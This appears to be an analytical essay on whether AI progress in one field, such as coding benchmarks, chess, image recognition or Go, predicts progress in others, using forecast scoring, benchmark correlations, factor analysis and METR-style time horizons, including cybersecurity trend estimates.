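Defenders of chess have a reply. Once a machine can do a task, people tend to strike it off the list of things that require intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. Shannon foresaw it. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) he wrote that a skilful chess machine would force us either to admit that mechanised thinking is possible or to restrict our concept of thinking further. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter took the second course. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said, and he compared playing chess without deep thinking to flying without flapping one's wings. (Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to the 1997 victory, but the article he quotes it from dates from 1996, the year Kasparov won the first match.)

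The AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as AI once a machine masters it, can mislead anyone who measures AI progress by a list of unsolved tasks. If people delete each mastered task from the list, the share mastered stays at zero however much machines improve. A fair measure requires fixing the list beforehand and keeping mastered tasks such as chess on it.

Chess is still a poor proxy, because a proxy has to predict other abilities and minimax search had little use outside similar games. Whether chess requires thought is a separate question about how to describe Deep Blue's ability. Hofstadter changed his view of chess when he learned how a machine could play it, which seems a sensible response to new evidence and not just a way of changing the standard after a machine had met it.

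### Image recognition

Image recognition became the favourite gauge of AI progress after the 2012 round of ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as an error if none of them was right. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto cut the rate to 15.3% with AlexNet, a neural network (a program with many adjustable connections that learns from examples). The runner-up had 26.2%, no better than the previous year's winner, so the year's progress came entirely from the new method.

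Technology companies took this as a sign that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, would work on much more than photographs. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013. The companies were right about the method, but it had succeeded in speech recognition before images, contrary to the popular story. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft reported that a deep network had cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. AlexNet reduced errors on photographs by about two fifths a year later. Hinton and his students had been applying deep networks to speech since 2009, and AlexNet grew partly out of that work.

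Translation changed later. In 2014 Sutskever and two colleagues, by then at Google, built a neural network that translated English into French slightly better than a standard system of the older, phrase-matching kind. Google began to replace its own phrase-matching system in 2016. Its researchers reported 60% fewer errors on average, though they tested only isolated, simple sentences.

Unlike chess, image recognition improved for the same reasons as other subfields: large datasets, graphics chips and deep neural networks. In 2012, someone who took AlexNet as a sign only that other subfields would also enter a new phase of progress would have been right.

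ImageNet was a much worse proxy for when other subfields would advance and how fast. Speech led images by a year and translation followed images by two to four years, an order that nobody could have predicted from the ImageNet scores. Translation networks also had a different design from AlexNet, which somebody had to invent before more data and faster chips could help. By 2017, the contest's last year, the winning error rate was down to about 2.3%. That left so little room for improvement that forecasters relying on ImageNet had nothing left to extrapolate, just as language models were about to make their largest gains. Even some tasks that depend heavily on vision, such as driving, took much longer than the ImageNet scores alone would have suggested.

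### Go

Go attracted researchers because Deep Blue's method fails at it. A chess position has about 40 possible moves and a Go position up to 361, so a program that examines every move can't look far ahead in Go. McCarthy estimated in 1989 that the best chess program was three levels below Kasparov and the best Go program twenty levels below the Go champion. He expected closing the gap in Go to take a totally different kind of research. In 2011, Ensmenger wrote that the top Go programs still played only like advanced amateurs. He also wrote that some researchers hoped Go would produce the widely applicable theories that chess had not.

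In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It combined tree search with neural networks. One network, first trained on records of expert games, suggested promising moves, and another estimated who would win from a given position, so the program could ignore most of the tree. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and learned from the results of playing against itself. DeepMind trained it separately for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and the same algorithm beat the strongest existing programs at all three.

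In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth as many as Deep Blue, and played far better. Shannon had wanted this kind of selective search in 1950. DeepMind's success at Go was partly at odds with McCarthy's view that dividing the board into regions was "absolutely necessary", because DeepMind gave its programs no procedure for doing so. The networks may have learned something equivalent, though.

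AlphaGo's victory illustrated the rise of deep learning, as the Computer History Museum says, but progress in speech and image recognition had already shown it four or five years earlier. Kasparov saw AlphaZero as evidence that chess still had a role as a laboratory of cognition.

The two programs were good predictors of further progress only over a small range of problems. AlphaZero's method relied on exact rules that a computer can simulate, a clear result at the end, and as many practice games as there was time to play. Other board games share these features, so the method carried over to them. A conversation has neither exact rules nor a winner. Later language models learned mainly by predicting the next word in enormous collections of text, and AlphaZero's playing strength gave no indication of how well that would work.

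Go did foreshadow the later gains from training language models by trial and error on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer much as it can tell who has won a game. A forecaster in 2017 might have guessed from AlphaZero that tasks with a checkable result would improve fast once somebody found a way to apply such training to them. But the forecaster could not have predicted from the board-game results when that would happen, and it took most of a decade.

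### The 2016 expert survey

Three cases that people remember because they were dramatic can't show how often fields progress together. Forecasts that experts made in advance for many fields are better evidence. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

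Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared the median answers with events up to February 2023. Since "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it tried, he allowed the forecasts five and a half years. He judged that AI systems had reached ten of the milestones (90% confidence interval 7 to 15), compared with about nine implied by the experts' answers.

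Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. He originally reported 0.19 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023). Two days later he changed his mind about two milestones, deciding that AI had not met the survey's condition for winning at StarCraft, a strategy video game, but that it could explain its own play in computer games. The number of milestones reached stayed at ten, but the score in his corrected version (Levermore, 2023) is 0.21.

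The correction also shows how much a single milestone can change such a score. The experts had given StarCraft a 50% chance, so reversing the judgment on whether that milestone was met left its squared error at 0.25. They had given the explanations about 10%, so counting that milestone as met raised its squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 milestones, that adds 0.025 to the score, more than half the margin by which the experts beat someone who always answers 50%.

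Levermore then tested whether correcting for general optimism or pessimism would have improved the experts' score. It would have been 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to come sooner by the same factor, both worse than their actual 0.21. When he randomly reassigned the forecasts to other milestones, the score was 0.31, so the experts did know something about which tasks would come first. But he had the impression that AI had progressed faster than they expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game-playing and robotics.

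The table sorts his milestones by field and counts the surprises. A surprise is a milestone that the experts gave less than an even chance but AI reached, or one that they gave an even chance or better but AI missed.

| Field | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 | Surprisingly early | Surprisingly late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language and speech | 12 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Code, mathematics and science | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
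| Images and video | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Music | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Games | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every early surprise was in language, code or images, and every late one was in games or robotics. If the only cause had been a shared driver improving faster than expected, all the surprises would have been early, and moving every forecast to an earlier date would have improved the score. The late surprises in games are striking because the survey took place in the year of AlphaGo's victory, when games looked like the fastest-moving part of AI. Several of the game milestones that AI missed required something AlphaGo didn't have to do, such as mastering an Atari game after only 20 minutes of training.

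Four of the ten surprises were late, and those four were the games and robotics milestones. If field made no difference, a split this neat would occur by chance once in 210 times. But that figure treats the surprises as independent. Four of the early ones (writing Python code, two kinds of question answering and explaining games) came from large language models, so they are closer to one event than to four. If we count them as one, and the three late games as one, there are three early surprises and two late ones, and an equally neat split would occur by chance once in ten times. The fields in the table were also grouped after the fact, which makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The survey is decent evidence that the experts' errors didn't all run in the same direction, but weak evidence about any particular field.

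Whether a milestone came early can also depend on its wording. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an informal contest essay on the forecasting website Metaculus, counts StarCraft as early because the site's forecasters still expected such a win to be six months away when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional player in January 2019. Levermore counted StarCraft as late because the survey's milestone was a program that could beat the best players while seeing only what they see on the screen. The essay also counts programming as early, as Levermore did, and it found no surprise in poker or in predicting the shapes of proteins.

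### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had a clear answer by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not biased towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled. Forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. They also somewhat overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but by too little to rule out chance.

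These categories are kinds of measurement, not subfields, so the tournament's results can't be used to determine whether vision and language sped up together. The results are relevant to a different inference, from benchmark scores to the wider importance of AI. The analysis suggests that AI may have advanced surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lagged behind, but it also gives reasons for doubt. The supercomputer questions mostly concerned machines that run numerical simulations and don't train AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 or very soon after it.

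The forecasts weren't very good either. They narrowly beat spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers, and they did worse than the site's average for numerical questions. The results were somewhat better on a larger set of questions. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, the site's own review of 152 questions about AI, found that its forecasts clearly outperformed naive baselines.

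In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored his own AI predictions for the year and got a Brier score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a vague sense that a subfield was hot.

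## Do models that do well in one field do well in others?

Unlike chess programs and image-recognition networks, language models are given the same tests, and researchers now have enough scores to check whether the same models do best in coding, law, mathematics and other areas. This must be true for coding scores to rank models in general. Some people also take agreement between tests as a sign that AI has a single "general capability", but that inference is less certain because newer models are better at nearly everything, which could itself produce the agreement.

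### How well benchmarks agree

The simplest measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the models on two benchmarks, write *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* for the number of models, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

The result is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in coding and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in law. Four of the models differ by one place between the two fields, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

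Epoch AI uses ranks instead of raw scores because scores flatten out as benchmarks saturate, so two benchmarks can agree on the order of the models even if their scores don't lie on a straight line. It compared 17 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, and found a median correlation of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch's description of its analysis gives the last two figures the other way round and counts 15 benchmarks, which looks like a slip.)

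If scores roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.68 between two benchmarks means that the model with the higher score on one also has the higher score on the other about 75% of the time. At 0.79, this happens about 80% of the time. Using benchmarks from the same field therefore adds only about five percentage points, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank models by their coding scores.

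There are two reasons to be cautious about these correlations. The first is the small sample. An observed correlation of 0.73 among five models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 1, though a median over many pairs is steadier. The second is the spread of release dates. Epoch points out that the models with METR time horizons range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test. A benchmark that covers only models from December 2024 onwards leaves more room for rankings to differ.

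### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The broad agreement between benchmarks led Epoch AI to summarise each model in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A plain average of scores wouldn't work, since most models have taken different tests, and 60% on a hard benchmark is worth more than 60% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead estimate how capable the models are and how difficult the benchmarks are at the same time. If *C* is a model's capability, *D* a benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, then

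expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

This is the same kind of logistic curve that METR uses, with capability in place of the time horizon and difficulty in place of task length. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

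On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97 and GPT-5 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of 17%, 47% and 93%. On a harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, it predicts 0.4%, 2% and 20%. The harder benchmark barely separates the two older models, and GPT-5 scores near the maximum on the easier one, but together the benchmarks cover the whole range of capability across the three models.

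In practice, a computer starts with the known scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that reproduce them with the smallest squared errors. It can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as another model shares a benchmark with each of them or a longer chain of shared benchmarks connects them. The original dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

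Like the shared driver *g*, capability has no natural unit or zero point. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its public index. It requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Ho and colleagues use a single number for ability because it is simple, though they know ability is more complex, and it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, although most of those scores had been used to fit it. In a harder test, they related capability to METR's time horizons in about 60% of the models that had both and checked the relation on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon,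 compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This supports the idea of a general index, but the models span several years, and horizons and benchmark scores both rose over that time.

The formula's errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models beat the predictions and several Claude models fell short. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Because Epoch scales these indices to match the general one, they can show that a model is relatively good at mathematics, but not that AI as a whole is better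 at mathematics than at coding.

What counts as "general" also depends on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight.

### Principal components and "Claudiness"

Analysts can use principal component analysis to look for what a single number misses. They put all the benchmarks on a comparable scale and find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component would account for all the variance if every benchmark measured the same thing without error, while each component would account for 1/*p* of it if there were *p* unrelated benchmarks.

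When every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*p* − 1) × *r*) / *p*

If 12 benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.79, the first principal component explains 81% of the variance. A large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation, and we shouldn't count it as additional evidence of a general ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component of benchmark scores explains about half their variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. The largest is 0.30, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and even the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, has a weight of 0.19. A general ability would produce this pattern, but so would models getting better at everything at the same time.

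The second component is much weaker. Epoch compared it with the components of random data of the same shape (parallel analysis) and found it borderline. It has large positive weights on agentic tasks, such as simulated office work (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35 and 0.37 on two tests), and negative weights on video comprehension (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath problems (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the essay calls it "Claudiness".

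This component is statistically borderline, but it matches what outsiders know about Anthropic's priorities. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the shared-driver model, this concentration is special effort, *v*. It matters for anyone who uses coding as a proxy because, after accounting for general capability, models differ most in how well they do agentic work relative to vision and mathematics. Epoch filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made the models' profiles look more regular than they are.

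### The problem of release dates

Two unrelated skills can be strongly correlated. In the following invented example, developers release four models a year, and researchers test them on writing code and reading maps.

| | 2023: code | 2023: maps | 2024: code | 2024: maps | 2025: code | 2025: maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 24 | 18 | 44 | 38 | 64 | 58 |
| Second model | 28 | 26 | 48 | 46 | 68 | 66 |
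| Third model | 32 | 14 | 52 | 34 | 72 | 54 |
| Fourth model | 36 | 22 | 56 | 42 | 76 | 62 |

Within each year, the rank correlation between code and maps is exactly zero, so knowing which of that year's models is best at coding doesn't help predict which is best at maps. Across all twelve models, however, the rank correlation is 0.90 and the first principal component explains 97% of the variance, so an analyst who ignored the dates would conclude that the models differ in a strong general ability.

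The usual remedy is date adjustment: fit a trend line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analyse only the deviations from the line. For two benchmarks A and B and a release date *t*, the correlation that remains is

*r*(AB without *t*) = ( *r*(AB) − *r*(A*t*) × *r*(B*t*) ) / √( (1 − *r*(A*t*)²) × (1 − *r*(B*t*)²) )

These correlations are calculated from the scores, not their ranks. In the example, code and maps correlate at 0.93, and each correlates with the year at about 0.964. Since 0.964 × 0.964 is 0.93, the numerator is zero, so there is no correlation between code and maps after controlling for the year.

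Date adjustment suits a buyer choosing between models on sale at the same time. A forecaster has to be more careful, because the adjustment removes the real improvement in newer models along with any coincidence of timing. In the shared-driver model, a high unadjusted correlation could mean that *g* raised both skills, or that unrelated special efforts raised them during the same years.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that release order inflates correlations between early and late models. On five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in tests of human intelligence. In an analysis of shorter periods using four benchmarks, the share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, by which time models that reason at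 length before answering had arrived.

Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign of specialisation but admits that four models are too few to confirm it. They are barely evidence for it, because random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average. The 92% is more informative, though it comes from only eight models. Llama 2 70B Chat appeared four months after GPT-4 and was far weaker, so release date can't be the only reason scores are correlated. Some models are bigger or better made than others of the same age.

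### A test with recent models

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied date adjustment to the 6 July 2026 version of a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests all the models itself under the same conditions. Zhu used 12 benchmarks. Four, which he calls economic, imitate paid work: professional assignments, jobs at a computer's command line, banking procedures and tasks that require software tools. The other eight mostly test scientific knowledge, scientific coding, physics, working with long documents and following instructions. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

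Zhu's method was factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis. With one factor, the model for a score *z* on benchmark *j* is

*z*(*j*) = λ(*j*) × *f* + *e*(*j*)

where *f* is the shared factor, λ(*j*) is the benchmark's loading, meaning how strongly it depends on the factor, and *e*(*j*) is whatever is peculiar to the benchmark, including measurement error. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A principal component mixes shared and peculiar variance, while factor analysis tries to explain only the shared part, called common variance.

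Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, but a single factor accounts for all of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in the models' scores on it.

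Adjusting for release date reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the data don't show for certain that the share fell. Zhu had decided in advance that a drop of 15 points would count as large, and he reported that the result missed this threshold. But this analysis used one row per configuration, and he had originally planned to use one row per model. The planned version has 89 rows and shows a drop of 24.1 points. Release date probably inflates the general factor, but these data don't show by how much.

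The partial correlation formula gives a rough estimate of how much correlation may remain after accounting for release date. If release date explains 40% of the variation in each of two benchmarks, which is in line with Zhu's figures, a correlation of 0.79 falls to 0.65. Among models of the same age, a good coding model would still tend to be good at other things, but less reliably.

Zhu also asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks don't. They didn't form a separate factor under the rule he had chosen beforehand. In the three-factor version, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same factor after date adjustment. But a scientific coding test (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69) also had their highest loadings on that factor, so it isn't purely economic.

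In a second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks. He fitted each prediction on some of the configurations and checked it on the rest. The table gives the best result for each kind of information, averaged over the four economic benchmarks.

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
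| First factor alone | 11% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors and facts about the model | 80% |

The plain average did very well, leaving 23% of the variation unexplained. Three factors reduced this to 19%, a modest gain with an interval that excludes zero. They also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the information they add to the average is not specific to economic work.

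That advantage appeared only with linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With tree learners, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into groups, the average beat the three factors on all four economic benchmarks by much wider margins. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they had the smallest errors. This is sensible because there are only 96 rows, and trees can easily become less accurate when given more inputs on so little data. Still, the average predicted well with every method, while the case for several factors depends on which method is used.

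The first factor's 11% is odd for something that should represent general ability, which is another reason not to rely much on the 74.5%. The 77% is more reliable, but it makes the general index look slightly better than it is, because Zhu predicted the original scores rather than date-adjusted ones and the 11 benchmarks always included the other three economic ones. Predictions should be less accurate for a buyer comparing models from the same month.

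### How many abilities?

Kearns studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the number of parameters (adjustable connections) in each model is public, so he could adjust for size instead of date. Across 19 reasoning tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.64. Two tasks about looking up facts in a list correlated at 0.93, while judging statements about sport and solving puzzles about liars correlated at only 0.11. When he removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average fell to 0.48, so the agreement was weaker but still clear. At that level, whichever of two models does better on one task would also do better on another about 67% of the time, down from 73% before the adjustment.

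When Kearns analysed the raw scores, the first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. When he applied a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, he found three factors that accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Including model size as a cause of ability hardly changed these shares, so the new scale broke up the dominant factor, not the adjustment for size. Zhu admits that he had misread this result when he set his 15-point threshold. On his own data, the same kind of transformation raised the first factor's share to 91.8%. The first factor's share is a poor basis for claims about how general AI is, because a change of scale can move it so far in either direction. The average correlation is easier to interpret.

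The number of factors varies just as much. Parallel analysis suggested one factor in Zhu's data and five in Kearns's, and Zhu cites earlier work that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor that accounted for 75% of the total variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. But those scores, like Zhu's, came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are not fully independent.

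Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard and warn that many are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models. The sample therefore contains far fewer independent observations than its size suggests. They favour a structure with one general factor and an additional factor for each benchmark. They also found that as models get bigger, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

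In September 2026 researchers extended Epoch's index from one axis to four, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). They also added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. It is hard to place people and models on a single scale because most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did.

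However, only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score. The method had to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. To settle on one set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new version in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups and 18 of the models differently on the agentic axis. The results are good evidence that one scale can't describe both people and machines, but much weaker evidence that these are the right four axes. And because the method assumes improvement over time, it can't show whether the axes rise together only because newer models are better at everything.

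### The systems missing from the samples

Nearly all the systems in these samples are language models, because robot controllers, self-driving cars and programs that predict the shapes of proteins can't take the tests. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their domain, and it doesn't calculate a general value for systems with fewer than four benchmark scores.

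Even within language models, the samples provide little evidence about vision. Zhu left the only image benchmark out of his main analysis because requiring it would have cut the 96 complete rows to 66 at most. Analyses that include images show some signs of disagreement between benchmarks, as in Epoch's second component and the GeoBench results. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a classic intelligence test that involves completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But the study tested only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

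A coding score is thus a fair guide to which of two language models will do better at other work with text, and a less certain guide for work with images. It can't show whether robotics advances quickly in the same years that language models do. No system competes in both fields, so the only way to find out is to compare their rates of progress.

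## Do different fields improve at the same speed?

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) compared fields by applying METR's time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, which covered software, competition mathematics, science questions, operating a computer through its screen, driving and understanding video. The method let METR express results that have no common unit, such as a mathematics score of 80% and a car that needs help every 20 minutes, in human working time. The paper's figures describe the models of mid-2025, most of which are now out of date.

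### How METR put nine benchmarks on one scale

METR took human completion times from whatever data existed for each benchmark, using records of people's attempts for some and rougher estimates for others. Many people get exam questions wrong, so the average time understates how hard the questions are. To correct for this, METR divided the average time by the share of people who answered correctly. For example, a question that takes people 30 minutes on average, and that only half of them answer correctly, counts as an hour's work.

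To fit its usual curve, METR needs a model's result on each task. For several benchmarks it had only the overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope β. METR therefore assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce the reported score, given the lengths of the benchmark's tasks.

This works well for middling scores and badly for high ones. Take an invented benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that take people 15 minutes, one hour and four hours:

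| Overall score | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 | Horizon if the slope is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 70% | 3.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 19 hours | 7 hours |

At 90%, both answers are longer than the longest task, and the assumed slope changes the result almost threefold. If a model's predecessor scored 50%, the assumption would also change the apparent rate of progress, from 4.3 doublings to 2.9. METR accordingly treated any single benchmark's result as noisy and put more trust in the general picture:

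| Field | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | 4-fold to 64-fold |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not measured on a list of tasks | 20 months (0.6 doublings a year) | 1.5-fold |

METR describes the trends as similar, which is fair for computer use, where the horizons were far shorter but the growth wasn't obviously slower. But the rates it calls similar can produce very different growth. A horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, compared with fourfold for one that doubles every six months. Even within the first row, a forecaster who applied one field's rate to another could be badly wrong.

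### Where human time was the wrong measure

The method assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer. METR found two cases where this failed.

For answering questions about videos, the obvious measure of task length is the video's running time, but someone asked about an hour-long video can skip to the relevant part or search the transcript and finish in a few minutes. The models' success also varied little with the length of the video, so the slope relating success to length is close to zero and the horizon isn't meaningful. If a model answers 80% of questions about ten-minute videos, its horizon is about 50 minutes with a slope of 0.6, but more than three months with a slope of 0.1.

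The other case was SWE-Lancer, a collection of real freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid for them. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, found no clear relation between a job's price and whether a model succeeded at it, even though price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes. The reason is still unclear. These are software jobs, and METR designed the time horizon for software. A time horizon therefore applies to a particular set of tasks, and even a well-studied field may contain sets that don't have one.

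### A constant lag or a widening gap

Suppose two fields both double every *d* months and the horizon in one is *R* times as long as in the other. The slower field is then behind by

lag = *d* × log₂ *R*

A 50-fold gap is 5.64 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use lags software by about 23 months. The lag stays constant as long as both keep the same pace. Computer use in mid-2027 would then reach the level of software in mid-2025. Gaps of 40-fold to 100-fold give lags of 21 to 27 months. Under these conditions, coding would be a good proxy for computer use, provided the forecaster knew the lag.

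When fields improve at different rates, the gap between them grows over time. If one field doubles every 4 months and another every 20, then in 20 months the first grows 32-fold and the second 2-fold, so the ratio between them grows 16-fold. If they started at the same level, the slow field would then need four more doublings, or 80 months, to reach the fast field's current level, and this lag would grow by four months every month.

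A forecaster can't tell which of these situations applies by comparing the fields' levels only once. They need at least two measurements in each field, far enough apart in time for the growth to exceed the measurement error.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity now has some of the best data outside general software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the leading models, gives them self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports how quickly the models' time horizon on these tasks has grown. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, at a success rate of 80%. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much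 better than either trend predicted.

AISI didn't know whether the two models had started a faster trend or were an isolated jump, and it could hardly have found out from its tests. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, so there were almost no failures to estimate an upper limit from. Experts had attempted only a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI relied on estimates for the rest. The earlier trend was less fragile, since its doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

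The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an independent estimate by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm. Lyptus applied METR's method to 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The table compares Lyptus's two doubling times and AISI's with the corresponding figures for METR's software tasks. AISI calculated the last software figure from METR's data, and the other two come from METR (2026).

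| | Since 2019, 50% success | Since 2024, 50% success | Since late 2024, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.8 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
| Software | 6.5 months | 2.9 months | 4.2 months |

Cybersecurity was slower in every column, by between an eighth and a factor of two. The software row varies more than that, depending on the starting date and the success rate. The 2.9-month figure also predates METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons and so would lengthen it somewhat. The two fields clearly move at a similar pace, though the data don't show how similar. They also partly overlap, since METR's software suite includes cybersecurity tasks.

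The results also depend on how much computing a tester allows. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to keep models comparable over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. When Lyptus raised its own limit from two million tokens to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured.

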